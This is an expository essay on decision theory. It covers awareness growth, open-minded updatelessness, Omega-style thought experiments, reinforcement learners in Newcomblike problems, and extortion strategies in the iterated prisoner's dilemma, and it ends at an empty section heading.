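In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew gives the example of someone wondering about her friend Jan's politics. She thinks Jan may be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, with probabilities of 3/12, 2/12 and 7/12. If she learns that Jan isn't a conservative, then under Bayes' rule she drops that possibility and keeps the ratio between the other two, so their probabilities become 3/5 and 2/5.

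Suppose instead that she learns nothing about Jan but comes across the idea of a leftist for the first time. She had no probability for "Jan is a leftist", not even zero, so Bayes' rule has no prior to update. Her three old probabilities already add up to 1, so if she kept them all, the new possibility would get a probability of zero. Philosophers call discovering new possibilities *awareness growth*. It may add a possibility to the list, as here, or divide an old one, as when she finds out that there are two kinds of liberal.

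In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that in such cases the probabilities of the old possibilities should keep the same ratios to one another. Pettigrew rejects this rule because of examples like one from Anna Mahtani. A guest in Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. He thinks it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord, and since Bob is a tenant, he also gives "a tenant is singing" a probability of 1/2. Then it occurs to him that Bob may share the flat with another tenant. If the old ratios stayed the same, "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" would remain equally probable, so the other tenant would have no chance of being the singer.

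Pettigrew also adapts six arguments for Bayes' rule to awareness growth. The adapted arguments no longer support a single rule. Some allow any new probabilities, some impose a limit too weak to matter, and some require the old probabilities to stay unchanged when a possibility divides, which he thinks is too strict. Part of the difficulty is that nobody can plan for a particular possibility they haven't thought of, because thinking of it to make the plan would already expand their awareness.

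The argument for choosing a decision procedure once and keeping it is weak when an agent discovers possibilities it hadn't considered. An updateless agent's policy can include a response to every signal its sensors might deliver, but the agent chose those responses by weighing only the possibilities it had thought of at the time.

Pettigrew concludes that a person is bound by her prior only while she still sees the world through it. She tends to abandon it, though usually only a small part, when she realises that she would have started with different probabilities had she known of a new possibility. Suppose she assumed that Jan was a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then realises that Jan might be a leftist. This may change her view of Jan, but not her estimate of how many white rhinos are left. Sometimes she has good reason to change her probabilities. If she still gave each of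 the original three possibilities a probability of one third, she would pay £1 for each of three bets, one on each possibility, that return £3 if they win. She would break even if one of them won and lose £3 if Jan were a leftist, so she could lose money but not make any.

On his account, no rule determines when someone should stop relying on a prior, so two reasonable people may respond differently to the same new idea. This is a drawback for an agent that wants to be predictable, because a predictor would have to know how the agent rebuilds its prior as well as how it chooses.

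### The crazy predictor

Macé and colleagues apply awareness growth to the game of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who moves first and can forecast her policy perfectly. A normal predictor goes straight if it forecasts that she will swerve in response, and swerves if it forecasts that she will go straight regardless. Alice's payoff is -10 if they crash, -1 if she swerves while the other driver goes straight, and 0 if she goes straight while the other driver swerves.

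Alice may also meet a "crazy" predictor, which goes straight whatever her policy is. Such a predictor may be sane but have made a wrong forecast, or have bound itself because of an idea of fairness that has never occurred to her. Let p be her prior probability that the predictor is crazy. If her policy is always to go straight, she crashes only into crazy predictors and loses 10p on average. If her policy is to swerve whenever the other driver goes straight, she always loses 1, because normal predictors foresee this and go straight too. She should therefore plan to swerve if p is above 10%.

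Now suppose that Alice committed to going straight when she was certain that the other driver, a predictor, would swerve. The possibility of a crazy predictor occurs to her only after the other driver goes straight.

A rigid agent, which Macé and colleagues call "closed-minded", carries on as if the thought had never come to it and goes straight. An agent that practises *open-minded updatelessness* does two things:

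1. It works out the prior it should have had at the start, if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now.
2. It follows the best policy by that prior, out of those that fit what it has already done.

If Alice thinks she should have treated the two kinds of predictor as equally likely, p is 50% and she swerves. Macé and colleagues use that prior only as a simple illustration. A more realistic Alice might ask what evolutionary process could have produced the drivers she meets, and how often it would produce crazy ones.

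The open-minded agent is still updateless. If Alice's rebuilt prior puts p at 5%, her expected loss is 0.5 from going straight and 1 from swerving, so she goes straight. A normal predictor would have forecast this and swerved, so if the driver in front of her hasn't swerved, he must be crazy. An updateful agent would draw that conclusion and swerve, but Alice still goes straight and crashes, for the same reason that an updateless agent pays Omega after seeing heads.

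Her openness also lets normal predictors take advantage of her. If such a predictor foresees that Alice will put p above 10% once she thinks of crazy drivers, it can make her think of them by going straight. She then swerves and loses 1, whereas she would have lost nothing if she had stayed rigid. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary gains by making it aware of something, and the agent's revised policy does worse against that adversary than its old one would have.

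They therefore define a second open-minded agent, which revises its policy except where doing so would make it exploitable. In this game, the exception applies and the agent goes straight. The table shows what each agent gets, with the average calculated using a rebuilt prior of 50%.

| Agent | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Open-minded | −1 | −1 | −1 |
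| Open-minded unless exploitable | 0 | −10 | −5 |

No agent can always have both the best policy by its rebuilt prior and complete safety from this kind of exploitation. Macé and colleagues prefer the best policy. Their choice is hard to dispute on their figures, in which Alice gives up 1 to normal predictors to save 9 with crazy ones, but those figures come from the rebuilt prior. If only 1% of predictors are in fact crazy, rigid Alice loses 0.1 on average, while open-minded Alice loses 1 every time.

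Another problem with rigidity is that it sometimes leaves the agent without an instruction, because a newly discovered rule may make the planned act impossible. Macé and colleagues don't think this is very serious, since the agent could take the possible act closest to the planned one, or be open-minded only in such cases.

### Acting on a reconstructed prior

An open-minded agent has to work out a prior that it never held. The philosopher Christopher Meacham reached a similar idea by asking whether bad results count against a decision theory when the agent could have avoided them by binding itself.

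Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, discusses a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one after another over two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking the one in front of her. So she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could have bound herself to take only the first ten, she would have had almost the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

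Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case in 2004, blamed the result on Eve's inability to bind herself, not on her decision theory. Meacham objects that this would equally excuse causal decision theorists for ending up poor in Newcomb's problem, since they too would do well if they could bind themselves in time.

His own proposal came up when LessWrong contributors discussed open-minded updatelessness. As one of them recalled it, the agent estimates the probabilities it started with, finds the plan with the highest expected utility under those probabilities, and carries out its part. Like an updateless agent, it therefore pays Omega even if it first hears of the game after the coin toss.

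Meacham's agent tries to recover its initial probabilities, whereas the open-minded agent tries to improve on them. One participant in the discussion suggested reading Meacham's "initial probabilities" as those the agent would have had if it had been more aware, which would make the two proposals nearly the same. Kokotajlo, who had described commitment races, was suspicious of both. To reconstruct a prior, an agent has to set aside everything it has observed while keeping everything it has worked out by reasoning, and he doubted that the two can be cleanly separated. There is also no agreed way to determine what probability an agent should have given to a mathematical statement before it found the proof.

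### Paying every week

Even an agent that was aware of everything from the start may find it hard to keep to its prior. Demski's case, in which Omega asks for $100 every week based on a single coin toss, shows this even if Omega is honest. In the version in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, the coin lands heads and Omega will keep returning every week forever. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 each week that it predicted the agent would have paid on heads.

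Under the agent's prior, each weekly payment is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, no matter how many weeks have passed. A rigid updateless agent therefore keeps paying as long as it can. After 50 years, it has given Omega $260,000 and received nothing.

Demski expects many readers to feel foolish well before then. But the repetition changes less than it seems to, because Omega could have come once and asked for a regular payment, as one commenter noted. Someone who accepts the argument for paying a single $100 has no obvious reason to object to instalments. Demski agreed that the story mainly persuades people who already share his doubts.

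He then replaces the coin with a binary digit of pi, and Omega uses the same digit every week. For an agent that gives each value a probability of 1/2, the calculation is the same as before. But unlike the coin flip, the digit could never have been different, so the payments are meant to earn a reward in a world that is not even possible. If the agent keeps its original probabilities, it continues to pay even after it has calculated the digit and checked the result. For this reason, one reader who was content to pay on the coin would not pay on pi.

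The strength of the argument for paying also depends on which digit Omega uses. Demski finds the argument fairly convincing for a very late digit but less so for an early one. An agent that could easily have looked up the digit beforehand has little reason to treat it as a fair coin.

### Updatelessness against learning

Demski takes these cases as signs of a wider conflict between updatelessness and learning. People who argue that an updateless agent pays Omega assume that its prior matches the puzzle. A real agent must find out which puzzle it is in, so it has to start with a broad prior over many possible worlds. Some of those worlds will be as odd as the one whose lizards reward updateful behaviour, and a rigid agent never stops weighing them in its decisions. Even after it learns exactly what situation it is in, it may therefore choose an action for its benefits in a different one.

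One remedy is to let the agent's prior lag behind its current beliefs. Under a condition that Demski calls Eventual Learning, an agent at time t chooses the policy that is best by the beliefs it held at some earlier time f(t), where f(t) grows without limit. Suppose the lag is ten weeks. An agent facing weekly demands on a single coin pays ten times, a total of $1,000, and then stops, because by the eleventh week its ten-week-old beliefs include the result of the toss. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent always pays, because its ten-week-old beliefs never include the latest result. The lag thus preserves most of the appeal of updateless choice without requiring the agent to keep paying forever on one old coin.

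However, such an agent lacks self-endorsement. Before the single toss, it values its ten payments at $49,500 and would value a lifetime of them far more, so it would like to bind itself to go on paying. Demski attributes this objection to an imaginary Bayesian and replies that a strictly updateless agent with a poor prior might also want to rewrite itself. In 2024 he knew of no theorem that ruled this out, but in 2025 he and colleagues sketched several such results. They weaken his reply only slightly, because the agents in them judge their own future choices by a prior that they trust, and Demski's complaint is that a broad prior doesn't deserve such trust. He uses Eventual Learning mainly to show what strict updatelessness gives up, and doesn't insist that rationality requires it.

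Demski bases his own position on a different thought experiment. Suppose designers know exactly what people value and want to build an updateless AI, so they only have to choose its prior. The natural choice is the prior that people themselves have, but nobody can write that down. Suppose the designers have narrowed it to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one, even at half weight, would be disastrous. They would want the AI to find out which candidate is right and then use it, rather than give weight to both forever. Demski thinks people are in the same position about their own priors. He concludes that an agent should be updateful about which prior is correct, and updateless about other matters once it has a prior it can endorse.

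A commenter objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already do this, because its policy can depend on what it finds out. Demski answered with the example of an AI that can fill the universe with either puppies or rainbows. The AI thinks puppies and rainbows are equally likely to be what matters, and it will find out which. A universe of puppies is worth 90 if puppies are what matters, and a universe of rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows are, because rainbows are easier to make. Under each hypothesis, the first column below counts only what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true. The second column also counts what the AI would have made in the other world.

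| Policy | Own world only | Both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whichever turns out to matter | 95 | 95 |

In the first column, the updateless AI learns as the commenter expected. In the second, it makes rainbows even after discovering that only puppies matter, because rainbows would have been so valuable under the other hypothesis. Demski calls hypotheses of the second kind "nosy neighbours". His point is that a broad prior contains a great deal that makes little sense, so doubts about whether these hypotheses make sense don't exclude them.

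It is less clear what his open-minded agent does about the weekly coin. For an early digit of pi, the agent can argue that 1/2 was never a sensible starting probability. It can't argue this for a fair coin, since heads is no evidence that the coin was biased enough to matter. Demski suggests treating the choice as a bargain between the heads and tails outcomes. If the agent has $500 and Omega will ask for payment five times, he chooses the number of payments that maximizes the product of the agent's final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails.

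| Payments | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $400 | $10,500 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $300 | $20,500 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $200 | $30,500 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $100 | $40,500 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $50,500 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then refuses, which is the Nash bargaining solution if each side would have nothing without a deal. But each side would keep its $500 without a deal, so the heads side loses by every payment and would never agree to one. Demski concedes that the heads side has nothing to gain from this trade alone, and imagines the payments as part of a larger bargain that nobody has yet worked out.

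### Updating on computations only

The pi example suggests a simpler compromise, which a reader proposed in reply to Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. The agent would update on what it calculates but not on what it observes. It would still pay Omega when the bet was on a coin flip, and still take one box from a predictor. But it would not have to keep a commitment that looked good only because it hadn't finished thinking. The reader hoped this would resolve commitment races reasonably, since no agent would lose by thinking clearly.

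The agent gives up whatever it could have gained by ignoring a calculation, such as the $450 that a policy of paying was worth in Soto's game with a digit of pi. The reader was willing to accept the loss, doubting that such games would come up often. An agent that did expect them could build a second agent bound to pay. Soto replied that bargaining between agents that can reason about one another may have the same structure as the game with pi, so the loss might not be rare. The agent would also have to design the second agent before it had thought much, and might design it badly.

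Such an agent can also lose by thinking. Suppose Omega has told it that the digit is even and asked for $100, and it hasn't done the calculation. The agent doesn't update on observations, including what Omega tells it, so it still gives "even" a probability of 1/2, and paying still has an expected value of $450. If it is the kind of agent that checks the digit, it will refuse to pay whenever the digit is even. Omega will have foreseen this, so the agent will get nothing whether the digit is even or odd. It therefore does better not to do the calculation.

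Soto also objected that no sharp line separates calculation from observation. He cited the philosopher W. V. Quine, who denied that truths of reason and truths of experience form two distinct classes. The reader answered that a designer can draw the line well enough in a program, between what comes in through the sensors and what the program works out internally. This definition has strange results, because an agent that calculates the digit in its own memory refuses to pay, while one that reads the same digit from a pocket calculator goes on paying. Another participant proposed asking whether unlimited computing power would remove the uncertainty, as it would for pi but not for a coin. This test treats both agents the same way, but an agent that knew exactly how someone had thrown the coin could also calculate how it would land.

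*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes a method that avoids drawing the line by subject. The agent briefly runs a logical inductor, a reasoner that improves its probabilities for unproved claims as it works. It uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy for using the results of a much longer run. A short run can't reach the trillionth digit of pi, so the agent adopts a policy of paying Omega regardless of what the longer run shows, and of using the longer run if a quiz host asks for the digit. The short run is enough to find an early digit, so the agent doesn't treat that digit as a coin flip. If the first run is too short, the agent commits to a policy based on poor guesses, and if it is too long, the agent already knows things it would have done better to ignore. The post expresses doubt that the method offers the insight a real solution would.

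### An adversary who chooses what to reveal

Omega can collect from a rigid agent week after week because the agent won't revise its commitments, but a willingness to revise gives other people a reason to influence which possibilities an agent considers. Kokotajlo raised this objection to open-minded updatelessness. Someone who knows that an agent is open-minded could threaten it in a way it had never imagined. The agent wouldn't update on the threat, but it would become aware of the new possibility, rebuild its prior to include people who make such threats, and give in. Agents would then compete to commit to outlandish strategies so that others would have to take them into account, which would restart the commitment race.

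A defender replied that this is no worse than full awareness. If Alice had known about crazy drivers from the start, she would have planned to swerve, and normal drivers would have taken advantage of that too. Others can gain only by making her aware of possibilities she would have wanted to know about anyway. Kokotajlo was not satisfied, because anyone who gives in to ordinary threats can say the same. If they had expected the threat, they would have planned to give in, but they are still worse off than someone nobody bothers to threaten.

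The reply is sound as long as the adversary can influence only what Alice considers and not how probable she thinks it is. Whether this holds depends on how she rebuilds her prior. Suppose she divides her probability equally among the kinds of driver she can think of, which are ten normal kinds and one crazy kind. Then p is 1/11, or about 9%, and she goes straight. If a normal driver mentions a second kind of crazy driver, p rises to 2/12, or about 17%, and she swerves, even though he has told her nothing about how common such drivers are. If she instead estimated p from what she knows about drivers in general, a longer list of crazy kinds wouldn't change it much.

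Alice's policy can also depend on how she came to think of a possibility. Suppose a normal driver sends her a letter about crazy drivers, and crazy drivers never write letters. She can then plan to swerve in general but go straight against anyone who has written to her, so the sender gains nothing by writing. This doesn't help in the original example, because both kinds of driver make her aware of the danger by going straight.

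Kokotajlo acknowledged that a rebuilt prior is probably harder to manipulate than ordinary beliefs. If an agent has already considered a threat, seeing someone make it doesn't change the prior. An agent can therefore protect itself by thinking of as many strategies as possible before it meets anyone, though it has an incentive to do the opposite in a commitment race.

A known willingness to revise can weaken deterrence. One critic argued that in ordinary Chicken, any way of taking back a commitment gives away value. If a driver can refit the steering wheel she has thrown out, her opponent has less reason to swerve. With the payoffs that Macé and colleagues use, the effect of being open to revision depends on c, the share of drivers who really are crazy. A rigid Alice loses 10c on average, and an Alice who always ends up swerving loses 1. The Alice who swerves loses 0.9 more per meeting than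 the rigid one when 1% of drivers are crazy, but 2 less when 30% are. The critic was right about a world in which every opponent is normal, but an agent that has just discovered a new kind of opponent can't be sure that it lives in such a world.

The critic also thought that Alice could allow for her ignorance from the start by reserving some probability for "something I haven't thought of". Defenders agreed that she should, and that it might save her from some rash commitments. But it is hard to estimate how well a policy would do against a possibility she hasn't thought of, and once she knows what it is, she still has to decide whether to use her old prior or a better one.

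An open-minded agent may decide to become rigid, but Macé and colleagues think it would do so only for one of three reasons. Rigidity may take less computation, the agent may fear that further revision will lead it to beliefs or aims it now rejects, or others may treat rigid agents better, for instance because a fixed policy is easier to simulate. The third reason is strongest where an agent's opponents can read its program. An agent there might become rigid just before a negotiation and keep only the possibilities it had thought of by then.

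## Learning from experience which choices pay

An open-minded agent revises its prior, but an agent can also adapt without a prior or theory, by repeating whatever has worked well in the past. Psychologists call this the law of effect. In *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, Oesterheld (2018) asks what an agent that learned this way would do in a series of Newcomb-like problems.

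Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem every day against a predictor that forecasts each day's choice with 99% accuracy. It tries both options many times and records its earnings. Its average approaches $990,000 on days when it takes only box B and $11,000 on days when it takes both, so it settles on one-boxing without considering cause and effect. The two averages estimate the result conditional on each act, which is what an EDT agent compares, and Oesterheld concludes that this way of learning leads to EDT. He calls the proof trivial but notes that the result surprises people. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes an experiment consistent with this conclusion. Ordinary reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behaviour to the rewards they receive, played versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma and learned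 the acts with the highest expected utility.

The agent learns something different if somebody opens the boxes every evening and it works out what the other choice would have paid.

| What the agent did | Average credited to taking only B | Average credited to taking both |
|---|---|---|
| Took only B | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Took both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Whatever the agent does, its records now show that taking both boxes earns $1,000 more. It switches to two-boxing, and the records continue to show the same advantage even though box B is nearly always empty from then on. Many learning algorithms are designed to minimise *regret*, the difference between what the agent earned and what the best single option would have earned in the same rounds. The two-boxer has zero regret but earns $11,000 a day, while the one-boxer has a regret of $1,000 a day but earns $990,000. Oesterheld, Demski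 and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, object to making low regret a requirement of rationality, because an agent may have to lower its actual rewards to achieve it.

The second learner never observes the payoff of the option it didn't take. It observes what is in the boxes and assumes that they would have held the same if it had chosen differently. A causal theorist could answer that this learner knows more, but that claim relies on this assumption, which the two schools dispute and no number of rounds can test.

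In the smoking lesion problem, an agent that learns from its own record may do better than critics of EDT expect. Suppose chance decides in each round whether the agent has the lesion, and the lesion doesn't affect which options it tries. It will then get cancer equally often whether it smokes or abstains, so smoking will earn it $1,000 more on average. If the lesion did affect which options it tries, its record would contain a misleading correlation between smoking and cancer, and it would learn to abstain.

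Learning from results doesn't by itself make an agent updateless. What the agent learns depends on whether it scores acts or policies. In a repeated counterfactual mugging with a prize of $1,000, an agent that keeps a separate record for the times when Omega asks for money will find that paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing, so it will learn to refuse, and Omega will stop rewarding it on tails. If it instead tries each policy for a few hundred tosses and compares the totals, it will find that paying earns an average of $450 per toss and learn to pay.

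### When payoffs depend on the policy itself

The daily predictor forecasts each act, including the agent's experiments. A predictor who has read the agent's program may know only the probability of each choice, not which one the agent will make today. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study learners that face this second kind of predictor in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). Their example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers can't tell which it has chosen, so a trial of the two styles will probably favour careful driving. But once thousands of careful cars are on the road and people know that they always give way, drivers will cut them off, and the benefits measured in the trial will shrink.

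In an ordinary model of reinforcement learning, the current state and the agent's action determine, perhaps with some chance, the next state and the reward. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, the next state and the reward also depend on the policy, meaning here the probability with which the agent takes each action in each state. Bell and colleagues consider *value-based* learners, which keep an estimate Q of the reward that follows each action. If there is only one state, a learner that takes an action and receives reward r updates its estimate by the rule

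new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × r,

where α sets how much weight the latest result gets. It mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and it explores the others less and less often.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. The predictor knows p and fills the opaque box with probability p. One-boxing then pays 10p on average and two-boxing pays 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole earns

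p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

| Chance of one-boxing | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to take one box every time. But a learner that usually takes one box and occasionally tries two gets 15 when it takes two, because a rare experiment hardly changes p. The learner then raises its estimate for two-boxing, two-boxes more often, and ends up earning 5.

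Bell and colleagues call a policy *strongly ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. Philosophers had already proposed a similar test for rational decisions, and one of the repairs to CDT that failed in the Adversarial Offer relies on it. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is strongly ratifiable. Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be strongly ratifiable, provided that the learner's estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the action with the highest estimate. If the learner stops exploring too early for all its estimates to become accurate, the policy need only be *weakly ratifiable*, meaning that the actions it takes are equally good. Always one-boxing is weakly ratifiable because it involves only one action. A learner may therefore keep one-boxing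 because it has stopped trying two-boxing.

This is compatible with Oesterheld's result. When the predictor forecasts each act, a learner that tries taking both boxes usually finds the opaque one empty and learns that two-boxing is bad. When the predictor knows only the probabilities, the learner usually finds the opaque box full and gets the contents of both. Bell and colleagues study this second case, which they consider more realistic for AI because a program's code can reveal the probabilities of its choices even if the choices themselves are random for practical purposes.

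### Learners that never settle

If payoffs change smoothly with the policy, a strongly ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, a man can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, who knows the man's policy, waits in the city where he expects the man to be. In an asymmetric version by Bell and colleagues, the man gets 10 if he avoids Death, 5 if they meet in Aleppo and 0 if they meet in Damascus. If he goes to Aleppo with probability a, his expected payoff is 10a in Damascus and 10 − 5a in Aleppo. The two are equal at a = 2/3, where each is about 6.67. This is the only strongly ratifiable policy and also the best policy.

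A learner that takes the action it estimates to be best, except when it experiments, and that experiments less and less often, can't settle on the right mixture because it never divides its choices two to one. A *softmax* learner can settle on it. This learner gives each action a probability that rises with the action's estimated value, and over time it gives increasing weight to small differences in value. In simulations of 5,000 rounds, softmax learners reliably found the right mixture as long as they increased this weight slowly.

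Slowness doesn't always help. In one variant of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the agent, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. An agent that always plays rock draws every time and gets 0. But this policy isn't strongly ratifiable, because occasionally playing paper would beat the opponent's rock. The only strongly ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns an average of (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3. In simulations, learners shifted from one favourite move to the next, and each phase lasted longer than the last. Bell and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that these learners never settle.

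They suggest letting a learner estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. This avoids the trap in principle, but they don't know how practical it would be. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the suggestion to small agents that rate policies by their lowest expected value across a set of hypotheses. But an agent that scores policies has far more to try. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 deterministic policies, compared with twenty action values to learn.

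### Learning with limited computing power

Oesterheld and colleagues set out a general standard for learners that can't work out everything that follows from what they know. Their *boundedly rational inductive agent* faces an endless series of decisions, with rewards between 0 and 1, and each time it makes a choice and estimates the reward. It also considers a list of hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option and promise a certain reward. The standard has two parts:

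1. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if its rewards in those tests fall ever further short of its promises.

They apply it to a simplified version of the Adversarial Offer. The agent chooses between a safe option, which pays 1/2, and a risky option. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the safe option in this very problem, and 0 otherwise. As in the original offer, an agent that knew what it was about to choose would prefer the other option, so it could never settle on a choice.

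The learning agent comes to choose the safe option almost every time. One hypothesis recommends that option and predicts a reward of 1/2. Its prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject it only a finite number of times. From some point on, the agent's own estimate must therefore be at least 1/2. The agent may not overestimate on average, so it must also earn that much on average. It can't do so if it often takes the risky option, which pays 0 every time the agent takes it. This argument doesn't depend on what the risky option would have paid when the agent didn't take it. The same reasoning leads the agent to one-box against a reliable predictor of its acts.

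Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents can exist by building one that holds an auction before every decision. Each hypothesis bids the reward it predicts, up to the wealth it has. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that predict too much reward run out of money, but a small allowance lets them bid again later. The agent therefore never permanently rejects a hypothesis, and it needs no prior to stay open to revision. It needs slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests, and the standard doesn't guarantee how well it will do by any particular date.

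When two of these agents play each other, the theory allows a wide range of results. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Either player can guarantee itself at least 1 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two suitable agents can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than 1. They may cooperate and get 3 each, whereas learners that minimise regret end up defecting. But one of them may also get much less than the other.

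### Selection among decision theories

A population can adapt even if none of its members learns anything, because successful types leave more descendants. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) simulated such populations to compare FDT with its rivals. In his prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 10 and the other player gets 1. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its opponent's type that is right 90% of the time. CDT agents always defect, simple cooperators always cooperate, and FDT agents cooperate only when the signal indicates another FDT agent.

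| Type | Against CDT | Against cooperators | Against FDT | Average in equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDT | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| CDT | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than CDT agents against the other two types, because they sometimes cooperate by mistake, but they gain much more from one another. In a population of 10,000, they soon took over. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, they never found cooperation worthwhile and did exactly as well as CDT agents. When CDT agents started in a large majority, FDT agents still won, but only because random mutations kept adding to their number. Without mutations, CDT agents continued to outnumber them by about nine to one.

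FDT also spread quickly when Topper simulated Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and a 99% accurate predictor. The result was less one-sided in his third game, where players name a number from 0 to 100 and try to hit two-thirds of the average. In a population of equal parts FDT agents, CDT agents and random guessers, the FDT agents name 21.05, exactly two-thirds of the average, and the CDT agents name 23.68. The random guessers gradually disappear, everyone else converges on 0, and the population stabilises at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. Topper acknowledges that his CDT agents play this game rather naively, since they don't try to predict one another.

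The prisoner's dilemma results show the value of recognising one's own kind more than the value of FDT. A program that cooperated whenever the signal matched its own type, without using any decision theory, would have earned the same payoff. Topper's defectors also cannot imitate the FDT signal. If they could, they would gain from it, as the disguised CDT agent does among Dai's TDT agents.

### Extorting a player that adapts

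An adversary can exploit a learner without running its program, as long as he knows that it adjusts its play to raise its own score. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed how in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012). They used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, as above, with the same two players meeting over and over. One of their "extortion" strategies looks only at the last round:

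| Last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Whatever the opponent does, these probabilities produce a fixed relation between the two long-run averages:

extortioner's score − 1 = 3 × (opponent's score − 1).

The extortioner thus gets three times as much as the opponent of any gain above mutual defection. The number 3 is the extortion factor.

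Suppose an adapting opponent ends up always cooperating, and let f be the share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates too. The table gives f = (11/13)f + (7/26)(1 − f), so f = 7/11. The opponent averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, and the extortioner averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73.

| How often the opponent cooperates | Opponent's score | Extortioner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |
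| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

Each step towards cooperation raises the opponent's score, so an opponent that learns from its own results moves all the way to the bottom row. It has correctly learned that cooperating raises its score, yet it ends with 1.91 per round, 1.09 less than it would get from mutual cooperation. The theory of bounded inductive agents doesn't exclude this result, because 1.91 is more than the 1 that each player can guarantee itself.

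A player that doesn't adapt can do better or worse than the learner, depending on its opponent. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, always gets the same long-run average score as its opponent. The extortioner's formula allows equal scores only when both are 1, so tit-for-tat scores 0.91 less against him than the learner does, and he scores 2.73 less than he would against the learner. If the extortioner can see that his opponent will never change, he has reason to abandon extortion and cooperate, which would earn him 3. The same logic applies to resisting a bully in Chicken. Press and Dyson pointed out that once a player understands the extortioner's strategy, the contest resembles an ultimatum, in which one side proposes an unequal division and the other accepts or refuses it.

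### Extortion in populations

Extortioners average only 1 against each other, because two of them sooner or later defect in the same round and neither ever cooperates again. Let a be the share of a population that always cooperates, while the rest are extortioners with a factor of 3. Extortioners then average 1 + 2.73a and cooperators 1.91 + 1.09a. The two are equal when five-ninths of the population cooperates, and everyone then averages about 2.52, compared with 3 if everyone cooperated. As with the 9-bots in the Extortion War, the extortioners spread until they meet one another too often to do better than the cooperators. Among tit-for-tat players, who get 3 from each other, a lone extortioner gets 1 and leaves few descendants.

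Later research supports this. Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in *Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2013) that extortion doesn't last in reasonably large populations, although it can help cooperation get started in them. Extortion survives in very small populations. It also does well when two separate populations evolve against each other, where it benefits the one that evolves more slowly. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin (2013) found that large populations favour generous strategies, which accept a smaller share of the gains than their opponents get.

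People also give in to extortion less readily than a simple learner does. In a 2014 experiment by Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski, volunteers played against programs that were extortionate or generous. The extortionate programs outscored each of their human opponents but earned less than the generous programs, because people refused to cooperate fully with the extortionate ones even though refusing lowered their own earnings.

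The finding about two populations is the most relevant to whether an agent should adapt. When one side learns quickly and the other hardly changes, the slower side in effect sets the terms of their interaction. But it gains only if the faster side actually adapts.

### Cheap honesty and expensive fraud

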